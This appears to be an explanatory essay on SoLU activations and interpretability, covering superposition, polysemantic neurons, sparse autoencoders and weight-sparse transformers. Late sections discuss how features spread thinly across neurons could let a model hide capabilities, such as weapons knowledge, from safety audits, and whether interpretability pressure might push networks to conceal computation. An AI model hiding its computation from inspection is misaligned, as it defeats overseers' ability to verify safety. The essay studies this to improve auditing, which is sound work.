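A sparse autoencoder is the obvious tool for finding the directions. Researchers could train one on a SoLU layer's pre-LN activations and another on its post-LN activations. Sparse autoencoders learn mainly by reducing the squared error of their reconstructions, so they tend to ignore anything that makes up a tiny part of the activation vector's squared length.

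Before the LN, the ±1 pattern has a squared length of about 0.0005 once we subtract the mean, compared with about 77 for a neuron with an input of 10. Failing to reconstruct the strong neuron would therefore add more than 100,000 times as much to an autoencoder's squared error. After the LN, both vectors have a squared length of about 2,048, ignoring ε. If smuggling occurs, the post-LN dictionary should contain a large group of features missing from the pre-LN one. These features should be active mostly on quiet tokens and involve many neurons.

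The number of neurons that a direction d effectively involves can be measured as

N = (Σᵢ dᵢ²)² / Σᵢ dᵢ⁴

which is 1 for a single neuron and 2,048 for a direction spread evenly over a layer of that width. A histogram of N for all the features in the post-LN dictionary would show whether there really are two tiers. With two tiers, many features would have N close to 1 and many others would have values in the hundreds, with few in between. The histogram might equally show a continuous range.

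An autoencoder will also find directions in noise, so researchers would need to remove the features it finds and check that the model's predictions get worse. They would also need a model with GELU and the added LN, because the features of an ordinary layer are often spread out anyway. A one-layer version of the LN-only model from the readability test would take little compute to train and would match the model Nanda proposed for the problem.

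### Fine-tuning the LN away

Another approach is to remove the LN from a trained model and see what stops working. Researchers have already done this with ordinary models. The post *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning for an hour* introduced the idea with a version of GPT-2, and Baroni, Khara and colleagues (2025) extended it to every size of GPT-2. The method replaces the standard deviation in each LN with a fixed number, such as its average over text, which makes the LN linear. Fine-tuning, a short period of further training, lets the rest of the model adapt.

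The ICLR 2026 version of *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* reports that removing layer normalization (LN) from GPT-2 XL, the largest model in the family, raised its loss by only 0.03. The amount of text needed for fine-tuning grew more slowly than the number of parameters, so the method may work for larger models too. Without a final LN, direct logit attribution gives the exact direct effect of each component.

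These results do not test smuggling, because GPT-2 never had a post-activation LN. Its normalization layers come before each attention module, before each MLP block and at the end of the network. They process the residual stream, where no softmax has shrunk the activations. GPT-2 also uses GELU, so it had no suppressed features for an LN to scale back up.

The same procedure on a SoLU model could, however, separate the two explanations for the LN's benefit. If the LN only makes training easier, fine-tuning after its removal should bring the loss almost back to where it was, as with GPT-2. If the LN carries features the model depends on, much of the added loss should remain, up to the 0.07 to 0.14 nats that the LN seems to have recovered in the original experiments. The 0.03 for GPT-2 XL is only a rough guide to what a harmless removal would look like, since it comes from a different architecture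 and different data.

Fixing the standard deviation would suppress the spread patterns at first. If it were fixed at 0.19, the value for a loud token in the constructed layer, the ±1 pattern would shrink to ±0.0025. But a neuron-aligned feature with an input of 4 would also fall, from about 43 to about 0.35, so some of the damage would be unrelated to smuggling. Fine-tuning can repair that damage by raising the neuron's input until it dominates the softmax, but it can repair a feature spread over the whole layer only by moving it into fewer neurons. Researchers would therefore need to track the spread directions during fine-tuning to see whether the loss recovers while those directions stay suppressed or only once their features have moved into dedicated neurons.

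## Whether the results support the superposition hypothesis

Small activations that carry hidden features would make a SoLU model harder to read, but they might also help explain why neurons are polysemantic in the first place. Elhage and colleagues treat their results as evidence for superposition. They don't set the argument out formally, but it runs roughly as follows:

1. SoLU penalises features spread over many neurons.
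2. With SoLU alone, models predict text only as well as GELU models 30–50% smaller.
3. The post-activation layer normalization (LN) lets spread features affect the rest of the network again.
4. With the LN, the lost performance returns.
5. The models' performance therefore depends on superposition.

In their summary, Elhage and colleagues call their results "moderate evidence" for preferring superposition to other explanations of polysemanticity, and in their discussion, the first real evidence, "albeit circumstantial". They claim only that smuggling may account for part of the improvement from layer normalization.

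The argument is somewhat persuasive. If a layer had enough neurons for all its features, and its neurons were polysemantic only by accident, then training the SoLU models from scratch could have given each feature its own neuron with little loss in performance. The drop in performance suggests that something the network needed did not fit this arrangement, and a shortage of neurons would explain why.

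However, a feature spread over many neurons is not necessarily in superposition. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) defines features as being in superposition if their directions overlap and a single decoder of a specified kind can still recover each one accurately enough. A layer could spread 2,048 features over 2,048 neurons along perpendicular directions, and SoLU would suppress all of them even though none overlapped. The argument therefore depends on ruling out other reasons for the fall and recovery in performance.

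### Features that occur together

SoLU can hurt a model's performance even if every feature has its own neuron, because it also penalises features that occur together. A single word in a court judgment might be part of a name, a citation, a quotation and a passage of formal English. If each of these properties has its own neuron, the neurons suppress one another.

In a layer of 2,048 neurons, a neuron with an input of 8 outputs about 4.74 when all the others have an input of 0. If 100 neurons have an input of 8, each outputs only about 0.08, 60 times less. No fixed output weight can correct for both cases, so later layers receive an unreliable signal from a neuron that responds to exactly one feature.

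The LN reduces this problem too. Ignoring the small constant ε, it gives the lone neuron a value of about 45 and each of the 100 neurons about 4.4, so the difference shrinks from a factor of 60 to a factor of 10. Even in a layer with no spread features, performance could therefore fall with SoLU and recover with the LN. How much this matters depends on how many strong features a typical token has, which nobody appears to have measured in these models.

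### Layer normalization as an aid to training

Elhage and colleagues originally added layer normalization to correct the scale of the activations and make training easier, and these effects remain a serious explanation for the recovery. When all 2,048 inputs to a SoLU layer are 0, its derivatives are only about a thousandth of GELU's, and doubling the width halves them.

This could also explain why SoLU alone hurt larger models more. The superposition hypothesis makes no clear prediction here, because a larger model has more neurons but probably also more features to represent. The scale explanation is weaker for models that applied the softmax in separate blocks, since the relevant width is then that of a block.

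Other researchers had already used an LN after the activation function for reasons unrelated to superposition. *NormFormer*, the 2021 design by Shleifer and colleagues, combines one with an LN after the attention module and a learned scale for each attention head. They compared it with ordinary models trained for the same amount of computing time, after tuning the learning rates:

| Model size | Perplexity, ordinary model | Perplexity, *NormFormer* | Reduction in loss |
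|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 21.09 | 20.34 | 0.036 nats |
| 355 million | 14.85 | 14.54 | 0.021 nats |
| 1.3 billion | 12.21 | 11.94 | 0.022 nats |

The largest of these models reached the ordinary model's perplexity 24% faster. Normalization also made training more stable. At 2.7 billion parameters, an ordinary model diverged with a learning rate of 0.0006, while the *NormFormer* version trained successfully at the same rate. These results reflect all three additions, so they don't measure the effect of the post-activation LN alone.

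None of these models had a softmax in its MLP layers, so the LN had no SoLU suppression to undo. The gains are much smaller than the LN's apparent benefit for SoLU, but Shleifer and colleagues added normalization to models that already trained fairly well. SoLU can shrink a layer's outputs by a factor of a thousand or more, so correcting their scale could easily help SoLU models much more.

### Controls for the two explanations

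The simplest control is the 16-layer GELU model with the LN, whose loss Elhage and colleagues did not report. Comparing its loss with those of GELU alone, SoLU alone and SoLU with the LN would show how much of the LN's benefit is specific to SoLU. For example, if the LN lowered the GELU model's loss by 0.02 nats and the SoLU model's by 0.10, then 0.08 nats of the benefit would be specific to SoLU.

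Even then, the 0.08 nats could come from better training or from restored features. To separate these effects, researchers could keep the layer normalization but block very small activations before they reach it. For example, they might set every SoLU output between −0.01 and 0.01 to zero, introducing the cutoff gradually late in training so that it does not stop the layer from learning early on.

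In the constructed layer with half its inputs at +1 and half at −1, the cutoff would erase the pattern, whose values after SoLU are below 0.001, but keep the 100 neurons that share the softmax, which are at 0.08 each. If the loss rose and then recovered with further training, the model could do without the small activations. If it stayed high, the model probably needed features that it could not move into neurons of their own.

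Without controls like these, the fall and recovery in performance are only modest evidence for superposition. We would expect them if the models relied on superposition, but they would not be very surprising otherwise. Someone who thinks these results are twice as likely with superposition as without it should move from even odds to two to one in favor of superposition.

### SoLU in a small autoencoder

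A student project from MIT seems at first to contradict the claim that SoLU discourages superposition. *The Effect of Activation Functions On Superposition in Toy Models* compares SoLU with ReLU, GELU, SiLU (a close relative of GELU), sigmoid and tanh in the kind of compression network used in *Toy Models of Superposition*. The network compresses a vector x of artificial features and then tries to reconstruct it:

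h = Wx, x′ = f(Wᵀh + b)

Here f is the activation function being compared. Each feature has a random value between 0 and 1 when present and is 0 otherwise. The students trained separate networks for different levels of sparsity. The loss is the squared reconstruction error, with more weight on some features than on others.

In the main experiment, the networks compressed ten features into five dimensions. SoLU networks put every feature in superposition at every level of sparsity, even when all the features were always present. ReLU networks mostly gave separate dimensions to the most important features when the features were common. GELU and SiLU networks generally put no more than two features in one dimension, even when the features were sparse.

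Another experiment compressed 200 equally important features into 20 dimensions. The students report that SoLU and sigmoid packed nearly 20 features into each dimension when the features were very sparse. But 200 features in 20 dimensions average only ten per dimension, so this cannot be a literal count. Elhage and colleagues estimate the number of features in such networks by adding up the squared lengths of their directions, which works if each represented feature has a length close to 1. If the students did the same, the average squared length was close to 2. Longer directions would help a SoLU network, because it needs larger inputs to overcome the competition between outputs.

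The students acknowledge that SoLU does not quite fit the task. They apply it to the output, where it makes the reconstructed features compete. SoLU needs an input of about 2 to output 0.9 for one feature when its other nine inputs are 0. To output 0.9 for all ten features, it needs an input of 9 for each. Overlapping feature directions can supply the extra input, because each feature then also raises the inputs for the others. Some of the superposition may therefore be a response to this competition.

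In a transformer, SoLU acts on a hidden layer, where training determines which features the neurons represent. The hidden layer of the students' networks has no activation function, so nothing in it encourages features to have their own neurons. An earlier toy experiment that applied SoLU to the output found less superposition overall than with ReLU but many more weak overlaps, so the result also seems to depend on how one measures superposition. The MIT project shows that competition fails to prevent superposition in at least one position, but it hardly tests what SoLU does inside an MLP block.

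### Computing with more features than neurons

*Toy Models of Superposition*, published three months after the SoLU paper, gives better evidence for superposition, using networks whose features the researchers chose themselves. Its compression experiments show that networks can store more features than they have dimensions. Another experiment, closer to an MLP block, shows that networks can also compute with features stored this way. Elhage and colleagues say that this paper supersedes the SoLU paper's discussion of the hypothesis.

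In that experiment, a network had to output the absolute value of each of its input features. ReLU neurons can do this exactly, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), but each feature needs two neurons. A network with 40 neurons can therefore handle 20 features without sharing neurons between them. Elhage and colleagues gave such a network 100 features of decreasing importance. Each neuron represented one feature when the features were common, but when they were sparse enough, the network represented more features than it had neurons and still computed useful approximations of their absolute values.

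The researchers worked out part of the method from the weights of a smaller network. One neuron might serve features a and b by computing ReLU(2a − b/2). It then adds half its value to the output for |a| and twice its value to the output for |b|:

- If b is −1 and a is absent, the neuron's value is 1/2. It adds 1 to the output for |b|, which is correct, and only 1/4 to the output for |a|, which should be 0.
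- If a is 1 and b is absent, its value is 2. It adds 1 to the output for |a|, which is correct, but 4 to the output for |b|, which should be 0.

The network corrects the large error with another neuron, which strongly inhibits the output for |b| when a is positive. This pushes the output below zero, and a final ReLU sets it to zero. The first neuron still responds four times as strongly to a as to b, so it would look like a neuron for a alone if judged by its top examples. Strong activations can therefore look cleaner than weak ones even in a network without SoLU or a post-activation LN.

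These experiments show that training can produce superposition when features are sparse and outnumber the neurons. Language models probably meet these conditions, because many facts and names are very rare in text. Elhage and colleagues suspect that superposition occurs in real models but claim to have demonstrated it only in "certain toy models".

They also suggest that superposition may effectively make language models much bigger. If so, the performance loss from SoLU alone looks rather small. A SoLU model performs like an ordinary model 30–50% smaller, so it would need roughly 1.4 to 2 times as many parameters to match an ordinary one. If ordinary models store many times more features than they have neurons, either SoLU alone left much of the superposition in place, or most of the extra features are so rare that losing them barely affects the average loss.

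### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

The SoLU work also assumed that a model with less superposition would have more readable neurons. The Anthropic group came to doubt this after later experiments. Bricken and colleagues report that they tried several times to force sparse activations during training, and even trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This eliminated superposition, but individual neurons could still be polysemantic.

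Bricken and colleagues explain the result with a model that has a single neuron, which either fires or does not. The data contain four equally common features, A, B, C and D. Exactly one is present at a time, and it determines the next token, which the model has to predict from the neuron alone.

If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts correctly whenever A is present. When the neuron is silent, the best the model can do is give B, C and D a probability of 1/3 each. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always has two possibilities left and gives each a probability of 1/2. With the usual loss of −ln p, known as cross-entropy, the two cases compare as follows:

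| Feature present | Loss if the neuron fires on A only | Loss if it fires on A and B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | ln 2 |
| B | ln 3 | ln 2 |
| C | ln 3 | ln 2 |
| D | ln 3 | ln 2 |
| Average | (3/4) · ln 3 ≈ 0.82 | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 |

The polysemantic neuron gives the lower loss, and its advantage grows with the number of features. With 100 equally common features, a model without any neuron has a loss of ln 100, or about 4.61. A neuron for one feature lowers this only to 4.55, because it rarely fires and so provides very little information. A neuron that fires on 50 features lowers it to 3.91.

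The example does not show superposition as Shi and colleagues define it, because their definition requires both features to be readable, and nothing in the neuron's output distinguishes A from B. The best possible estimate of A from the polysemantic neuron explains only a third of the variance in A.

The result depends on the loss function. With squared error between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, the monosemantic neuron has an error of 0 on A and 2/3 on each of the others, an average of 1/2. The polysemantic neuron has an error of 1/2 on every feature, so the two are equally good. Bricken and colleagues add that squared error can favour the monosemantic neuron if some features are more important than others. But language models train on cross-entropy, and the group concluded that changes to the architecture cannot make them fully monosemantic.

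The example weakens part of the original case for sparse activations, although it does not apply directly to SoLU, which is much less strict than a rule that only one neuron may fire. Elhage and colleagues had argued that a polysemantic neuron is ambiguous, so the network has to activate other neurons to resolve the ambiguity. Here, the network gets a lower loss by leaving the ambiguity unresolved. A SoLU neuron that responds to two unrelated things may therefore be a sensible compromise, and less superposition would not necessarily make it readable.

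The example still involves a shortage of neurons. With four neurons, the model could give each feature its own neuron and reduce the loss to zero, even if only one neuron could fire at a time. The example shows that a shortage can cause polysemanticity without causing superposition.

### Polysemantic neurons without a shortage

Neurons can also become polysemantic when there are enough of them for each feature to have its own. Barez and colleagues cite work by Lecomte and colleagues that demonstrates this, and Shi and colleagues discuss it as incidental polysemanticity.

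A simple calculation shows how chance could produce it. Suppose a layer has 10,000 neurons and only 1,000 features, and the random starting weights determine which neuron each feature settles on. There are about 500,000 pairs of features, and each pair has a 1 in 10,000 chance of sharing a neuron, so about 50 pairs should share one. The layer would need about 500,000 neurons to reduce the expected number to one. Training may later separate features that share a neuron, but the pressure to do so is weak if they rarely occur together and confusing them barely increases the loss.

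If polysemanticity were mainly an accident, an activation function that discouraged it should not have hurt performance much. SoLU alone hurt performance a lot, which counts against accident as the main explanation, provided that the drop comes from lost features and not from poor training. Accidental sharing could still explain some of the polysemantic neurons in a SoLU model, because SoLU passes two unrelated features almost intact if they use the same neuron at different times.

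Some neurons may also look polysemantic because, as *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points out, the different concepts that activate them share a word. A neuron that fires on "bank" in texts about rivers and in texts about money looks polysemantic if we count meanings, but it may just be responding to the word. The same problem could affect the left/right neuron. "Left" is also the past tense of "leave", so some of the text that did not fit the neuron's description may have contained the word in a different sense.

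### The status of superposition in language models

Barez and colleagues conclude that superposition in large language models "remains a hypothesis, not an established fact". In its favour, they point out that sparse autoencoders have extracted millions of features from language models. Many of these features are much easier to interpret than individual neurons, and researchers have shown that some of them affect the models' behaviour.

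The number of features is weaker evidence than it looks, because researchers choose the size of a sparse autoencoder in advance. Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 features on the same layer of 512 neurons, and concentrated on one with 4,096. An autoencoder can also split one of the network's features into several. Barez and colleagues add that the method can find interpretable features even where there is no superposition.

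High autoencoder scores don't establish superposition either. Shi and colleagues describe work by Korznikov and colleagues in which autoencoders whose feature directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored almost as well as fully trained ones on several tests. To demonstrate superposition convincingly in a language model, researchers would need to find more distinct features than the layer has neurons and show that the model can distinguish those features and uses them.

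## Whether a partly readable model is a gain

Elhage and colleagues consider SoLU an improvement even though they suspect that the post-activation layer normalization hides some features. Their main reason is that SoLU let them work out what many neurons do, including neurons in the first MLP layer, where they had made very little progress before.

### What the neurons revealed

The best-supported examples come from a one-layer model, where direct logit attribution lists the tokens each neuron makes more or less likely. Researchers can guess a neuron's role from the text that activates it, then check the guess against this list.

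One neuron appeared to fire precisely on base64 text. Its output weights raise the scores of mixed-case fragments that rarely occur in words and lower the scores of fragments of ordinary English. The neuron therefore makes the model more likely to predict that base64 text will continue. Other neurons respond to text in capitals, and to a number followed by a comma, as in figures of four or more digits.

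The check confirms that the neuron has this function, but not that this is its only function. Its output weights are the same whatever activates it. If an unrelated feature also activated the neuron weakly, it would still push the output slightly towards mixed-case fragments, and other neurons could cancel that effect.

Elhage and colleagues found that in models with 16 to 64 layers, neurons at different depths tend to play different roles. Early neurons often join tokens into meaningful units. For example, the model receives "Trending" as the tokens "Trend" and "ing", and one early neuron fires on "ing" only when it completes that word. Three others respond to "die", one each for German, Dutch and Afrikaans, and none fires on the English verb. Different neurons also respond to "<" in Python code, chat logs and web markup.

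Late neurons often do the reverse, splitting a word into the tokens the model has to output. One in the last layer fires on "st" and makes "rag" more likely, which helps the model write "stragglers". Another fires on "n" and makes "app" more likely, as in "nappies". Neurons in the middle layers tend to represent more abstract things. One fires on numbers only when they count people, and another seems to help with reading the columns of plain-text tables.

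Some neurons also appeared to split as models grew. A small model had one neuron for hexadecimal digits, while a larger one had separate neurons for particular digits, such as "3" in hexadecimal. Similarly, a single neuron for words that look English but are German in context was replaced by neurons for individual words, including "die". Many early neurons fit the pattern "token X in language Y", and recognising such families could make a network much easier to describe. In image models, recognising families of related neurons had simplified some circuits by a factor of up to 50.

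These findings are exploratory. Elhage and colleagues did not search GELU models in the same way, although they report that they could not find most of these things before training SoLU models. Their evaluators judged about a third of the baseline neurons readable at a glance, so an equally thorough search of a GELU model would probably have found some clear examples too. They also say they would not defend most of their interpretations with high confidence.

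Even if the interpretations were reliable, reading every neuron in a large model would take a long time. At 90 seconds per neuron, a million neurons would take 25,000 hours, and GPT-3 has several million. Elhage and colleagues add that even a description of every neuron would not explain the whole model, because people would still need some way to organise or summarise the descriptions.

### Open SoLU models as test material

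Researchers outside Anthropic have used small SoLU models to develop tools for this kind of work. *Neuron to Graph* automated the reading of neurons in a six-layer model with 3,072 neurons in each MLP layer, 18,432 in all. For each neuron, the method takes ten of the top 20 dataset examples and does the following:

1. It finds the token with the highest activation and cuts away the earlier text, keeping only as much as the neuron needs to reach half its original activation.
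2. It replaces each remaining context token with a blank and measures how far the activation falls, which shows which tokens matter.
3. It swaps the important tokens for likely substitutes, suggested by a small language model called DistilBERT, and keeps the new examples that still activate the neuron at least half as strongly.
4. It merges the results into a graph whose paths run through the necessary context to the token that activates the neuron.

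One such graph describes a neuron that fires on "everyone" after "except". A graph can also predict where its neuron will fire, so the researchers tested each graph on the ten held-out examples, counting any activation above half of the neuron's maximum as a firing. Precision is the share of predicted firings that were real, recall is the share of real firings that the graph predicted, and F1 combines the two. The last column gives the F1 of a lookup table that records which tokens activated the neuron and ignores context.

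| Layer | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 of lookup table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.27 |

The graphs beat the lookup table in every layer, but in the last two layers more than 60% of the firings they predicted were wrong. Later neurons need more context and respond to a wider range of tokens, which matches the pattern Elhage and colleagues found by hand. Processing the whole model took about 48 hours on one modest graphics processor, or a little over nine seconds per neuron.

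Researchers can also search the graphs. *Neuron to Graph* describes a neuron that responds to almost any token, as long as the token is part of a repeated sequence. Researchers compared all the graphs and found 60 pairs of neurons with nearly the same behaviour, including one pair in layers 1 and 4 whose graphs were identical. Another neuron had three unconnected graphs, for a Dutch phrase, an English one ("a fun, over the top") and a Swedish one. It looks polysemantic even in its strongest activations, so SoLU had not given every neuron a single clear theme.

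Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, object that the method works only for the uncommon SoLU models and fails on more complex neurons in later layers. The table supports the second point. The first is overstated, because the method needs only a neuron's activations and could run on any transformer. *Neuron to Graph* acknowledges, however, that it might capture less of the behaviour of a typical model, in which more neurons are polysemantic. A researcher who develops a tool on neurons that are unusually easy to interpret may overestimate how well it will work on other models.

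The test also covers only strong activations. If it uses values from before layer normalization, it can miss activations that matter in a SoLU model, because an activation below half of a neuron's maximum before normalization can be close to the maximum afterward.

### SoLU in small vision models

In *Exploring Superposition and Interference in State-of-the-Art Low-Parameter Vision Models*, Hollard, Mohimont and colleagues (2025) used SoLU for a different purpose, to find out which designs for small image classifiers rely on interference between features. They added SoLU and layer normalization to each design and measured how much accuracy fell. They ran most of the experiments on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories.

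The three designs are built from different kinds of block. Some versions use batch normalization, which rescales each channel using statistics from many images, and others use layer normalization.

| Block design | Normalization in the original block | Fall in accuracy with SoLU |
|---|---|---|
| Inverted bottleneck (MobileNetV2 and V3) | Batch | nearly 50% |
| Inverted bottleneck | Layer | 17% |
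| Sandglass (MobileNeXt) | Batch | 42% |
| Sandglass | Layer | 4% |
| ConvNeXt, with ReLU | Batch | 6% |
| ConvNeXt | Layer | about 1% |

Hollard and colleagues conclude that the designs with large losses depend on interference. They then built a block without the features they blamed for the interference, and report that it scaled better than MobileNetV2 and V3 on ImageNet, a much larger image collection.

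The conclusion about interference is uncertain, because they did not put SoLU where Elhage and colleagues had. They applied it to the output of each block, just before adding that output to the residual stream:

y = LN(SoLU(F(x))) + x

SoLU makes the original block's output channels compete, so a block that needs to write to many channels at once will suffer even if no features overlap. The experiment also lacks a version with the extra LN but no SoLU. In MobileNetV3, features overlapped more after training with SoLU, the opposite of what its designers intended. Nobody rated whether any channels became easier to read. The result does show that SoLU with LN can greatly reduce performance outside the transformers in which it matched GELU.

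### Hidden features and false confidence

Elhage and colleagues, who designed SoLU, also make the most serious argument against it. They say that the spread features they suspect in a SoLU model are arguably harder to study than those in an ordinary model. Someone who looked only at the SoLU activations could miss these features and believe they had understood everything.

A safety team could read all the clear neurons in a SoLU model and find none for instructions on making weapons. Even if the team interprets every one of those neurons correctly, it may wrongly conclude that the model lacks this feature, because the model could spread it over hundreds of neurons. In a GELU model, the feature would be part of the confusing activity of many neurons, so the team would at least know that it had failed to explain them. In a SoLU model, the same neurons may look inactive before layer normalization,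 so the team may not realize it has missed anything.

A partly readable model is more useful for studying a feature that researchers have found than for ruling one out. If they find a neuron for base64 text, they can test its effects and perhaps use it to change the model's behaviour, whatever else the model contains. But they can't conclude that a feature is absent until they know how much of the model's computation the readable neurons account for.

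The team could avoid part of the problem by reading activations after layer normalization, but the neurons would then look less clear. The strength of a feature spread across neurons would also still depend on whether some other neuron is strongly active.

Elhage and colleagues call the hidden features "a significant concern", but reply that they understand many more features than before and think that isolating more clean features is probably still a victory. This is a good reply if the aim is to learn what kinds of features language models have, but a weaker one if the aim is to certify that a model is safe, because understanding more features reveals little about the ones that remain.

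### Models that only look readable

The commenter who worried that researchers might select for models that only look easy to understand also suggested that such a model might be more dangerous than one nobody claims to understand. He suggested that interpretability methods in general might lead networks to hide their important computation, and compared this to CycleGAN, an image-translation system that learned to hide information about the original picture in its output.

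The comparison with CycleGAN fits SoLU poorly. CycleGAN was rewarded in training for reconstructing the original picture from the translated one, so hiding information in the translation directly improved its score. The SoLU models were trained only to predict text, and that objective did not depend on how their neurons looked to a person. The softmax denominator also could not help a network improve its score by hiding information, because layer normalization almost entirely cancels the denominator.

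Researchers have documented that SoLU shrinks some activations and that layer normalization can enlarge them again, which is a property of the architecture. The left/right neuron is limited evidence that trained models pass features through in this way. None of this requires the network to have adapted to avoid inspection, and there is no evidence here that it has.

The selection argument remains plausible even without camouflage. Researchers choose which architectures to keep, and Elhage and colleagues used a quick readability test to guide these choices until they lost confidence in it. Trying a few dozen designs puts far less pressure on a model than training does, but it may be enough if one design happens to have a side effect that improves the test score. SoLU probably has such an effect because it suppresses weak activations.

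Researchers could test for this by scoring each new design's readability on its strongest activations and on the full range of activations after layer normalization. If repeated selection raised only the first score, the designs would look more readable without being so across the full range.

### From activations to weights

Anthropic's interpretability researchers concluded, partly from the cross-entropy example, that changing the architecture would not make a language model fully monosemantic, and then turned to dictionary learning.

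In their survey, Barez and colleagues draw a different lesson from SoLU. They argue that training may still favor compressing information through superposition when the constraint is only local, and that this is a reason to constrain the whole network, for example by making most of its weights zero. They treat smuggling as an observed fact, which overstates the evidence, but their argument holds if smuggling is merely possible.

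In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept, until only about one in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. They also limited activations at certain points in the model, keeping only about a quarter of them nonzero at each point.

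Elhage and colleagues considered weight sparsity but saw a difficulty, because the residual stream has no privileged basis. Making every matrix sparse may largely remove that difficulty. Rotating the residual stream and adjusting the weights to match would eliminate most of the zeros, so the stream's individual channels are no longer interchangeable with arbitrary directions. Each neuron can also read from and write to only a few channels, which discourages the network from spreading a concept over many of them.

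Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which a model chooses between two continuations of a program, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit (a set of connected components) that could still perform the task well when everything outside the circuit was frozen at its average activation. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with equal loss on ordinary text from the training data.

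The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron in the first MLP layer detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. A second neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string, where it determines which closing mark the model writes.

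This is a much stricter test than asking whether a neuron's top examples share a theme. If the task depended on many small activations outside the circuit, freezing them at their averages would have harmed performance. Gao and colleagues also removed only the circuit, and performance fell sharply. Features hidden outside the circuit could still matter for other tasks, but they cannot account for most of the model's performance on this one.

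They also used their account of another circuit to predict a failure they had not yet seen. The model estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all preceding tokens. A long list should therefore dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list incorrectly. The model did make this error on long lists, as did dense models of similar ability.

Gao and colleagues' sparse models are much less efficient than models with SoLU, which slowed training by less than 1%. They call their models "extremely inefficient to train and deploy" and think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable systems. If one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, a model with 10 million nonzero weights has 10 billion weights in total, and the training method keeps gradients for all of them. Making a model of fixed size sparser also reduces its capability. Larger models improve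 this trade-off, but the researchers have not preserved interpretability beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

Sparse weights do not guarantee monosemantic neurons either. Gao and colleagues examined the nodes of the string circuit on all kinds of training text and found that only some had exactly one meaning. They chose three circuits that looked simple to interpret by hand, and each still took a researcher about a day. They have since begun training sparse models alongside existing dense ones, with learned maps that translate between the two sets of activations, but these results are preliminary.

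A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), examined single weights instead of neurons. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse transformers can be interpreted individually, far more than in dense ones. The models included a sparse and a dense transformer trained on the same simple stories. The exploration of SoLU neurons lacked this kind of comparison.

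### Whether ordinary neurons are enough

All these methods are based on the assumption that the neurons of an ordinary model are a poor starting point. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) question that assumption using Llama 3.1 8B, which has about 459,000 MLP neurons and no architectural changes for interpretability.

Researchers used a benchmark on subject–verb agreement, which tests, for example, whether a model prefers "are" to "is" after "The parents". They ranked neurons by their estimated effect on this preference, kept the highest-ranking ones and set the rest to their average activations. About 200 neurons were enough to preserve the preference almost perfectly, and removing those neurons almost eliminated it. Circuits made of sparse autoencoder features were no smaller for the same accuracy.

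Arora and colleagues give two reasons why neurons looked worse in earlier work. First, researchers had often measured the output of the MLP block, after W₂, where there is no privileged basis. Circuits made from the hidden activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made from those outputs. Second, researchers had estimated each component's effect with a noisy method, and a more accurate one closed the remaining gap. Using neurons directly also avoids the reconstruction error of a sparse autoencoder, which leaves part of the model's computation unexplained.

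They then asked a version of the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their method found 257 neurons with a large effect on the answer. They picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups. When they suppressed the group for Texas, the model named the capital of another state. For most of 50 similar questions, changing the activation of a single neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital.

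A neuron can be useful in a circuit without having a single meaning. The benchmark shows which neurons matter for one task, but the same neurons may do unrelated things elsewhere. In the Dallas example, one neuron in the group for Dallas responds mainly to Houston, and another that helps the model say "Austin" responds to words ending in "un". The researchers chose the 23 neurons partly because their descriptions made sense. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

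The result nevertheless weakens the practical case for SoLU. In 2022, changing the activation function seemed a promising way to make MLP layers usable for reverse engineering, but researchers can now trace some behaviours through the neurons of an ordinary model. Arora and colleagues suggest that mainstream architectures may even be becoming easier to interpret. Gated MLP layers may let a network hold more features while staying sparse, and mixture-of-experts models enforce sparsity directly by sending each token to only a few of many MLP blocks. Developers adopted both designs without giving up performance for readability.
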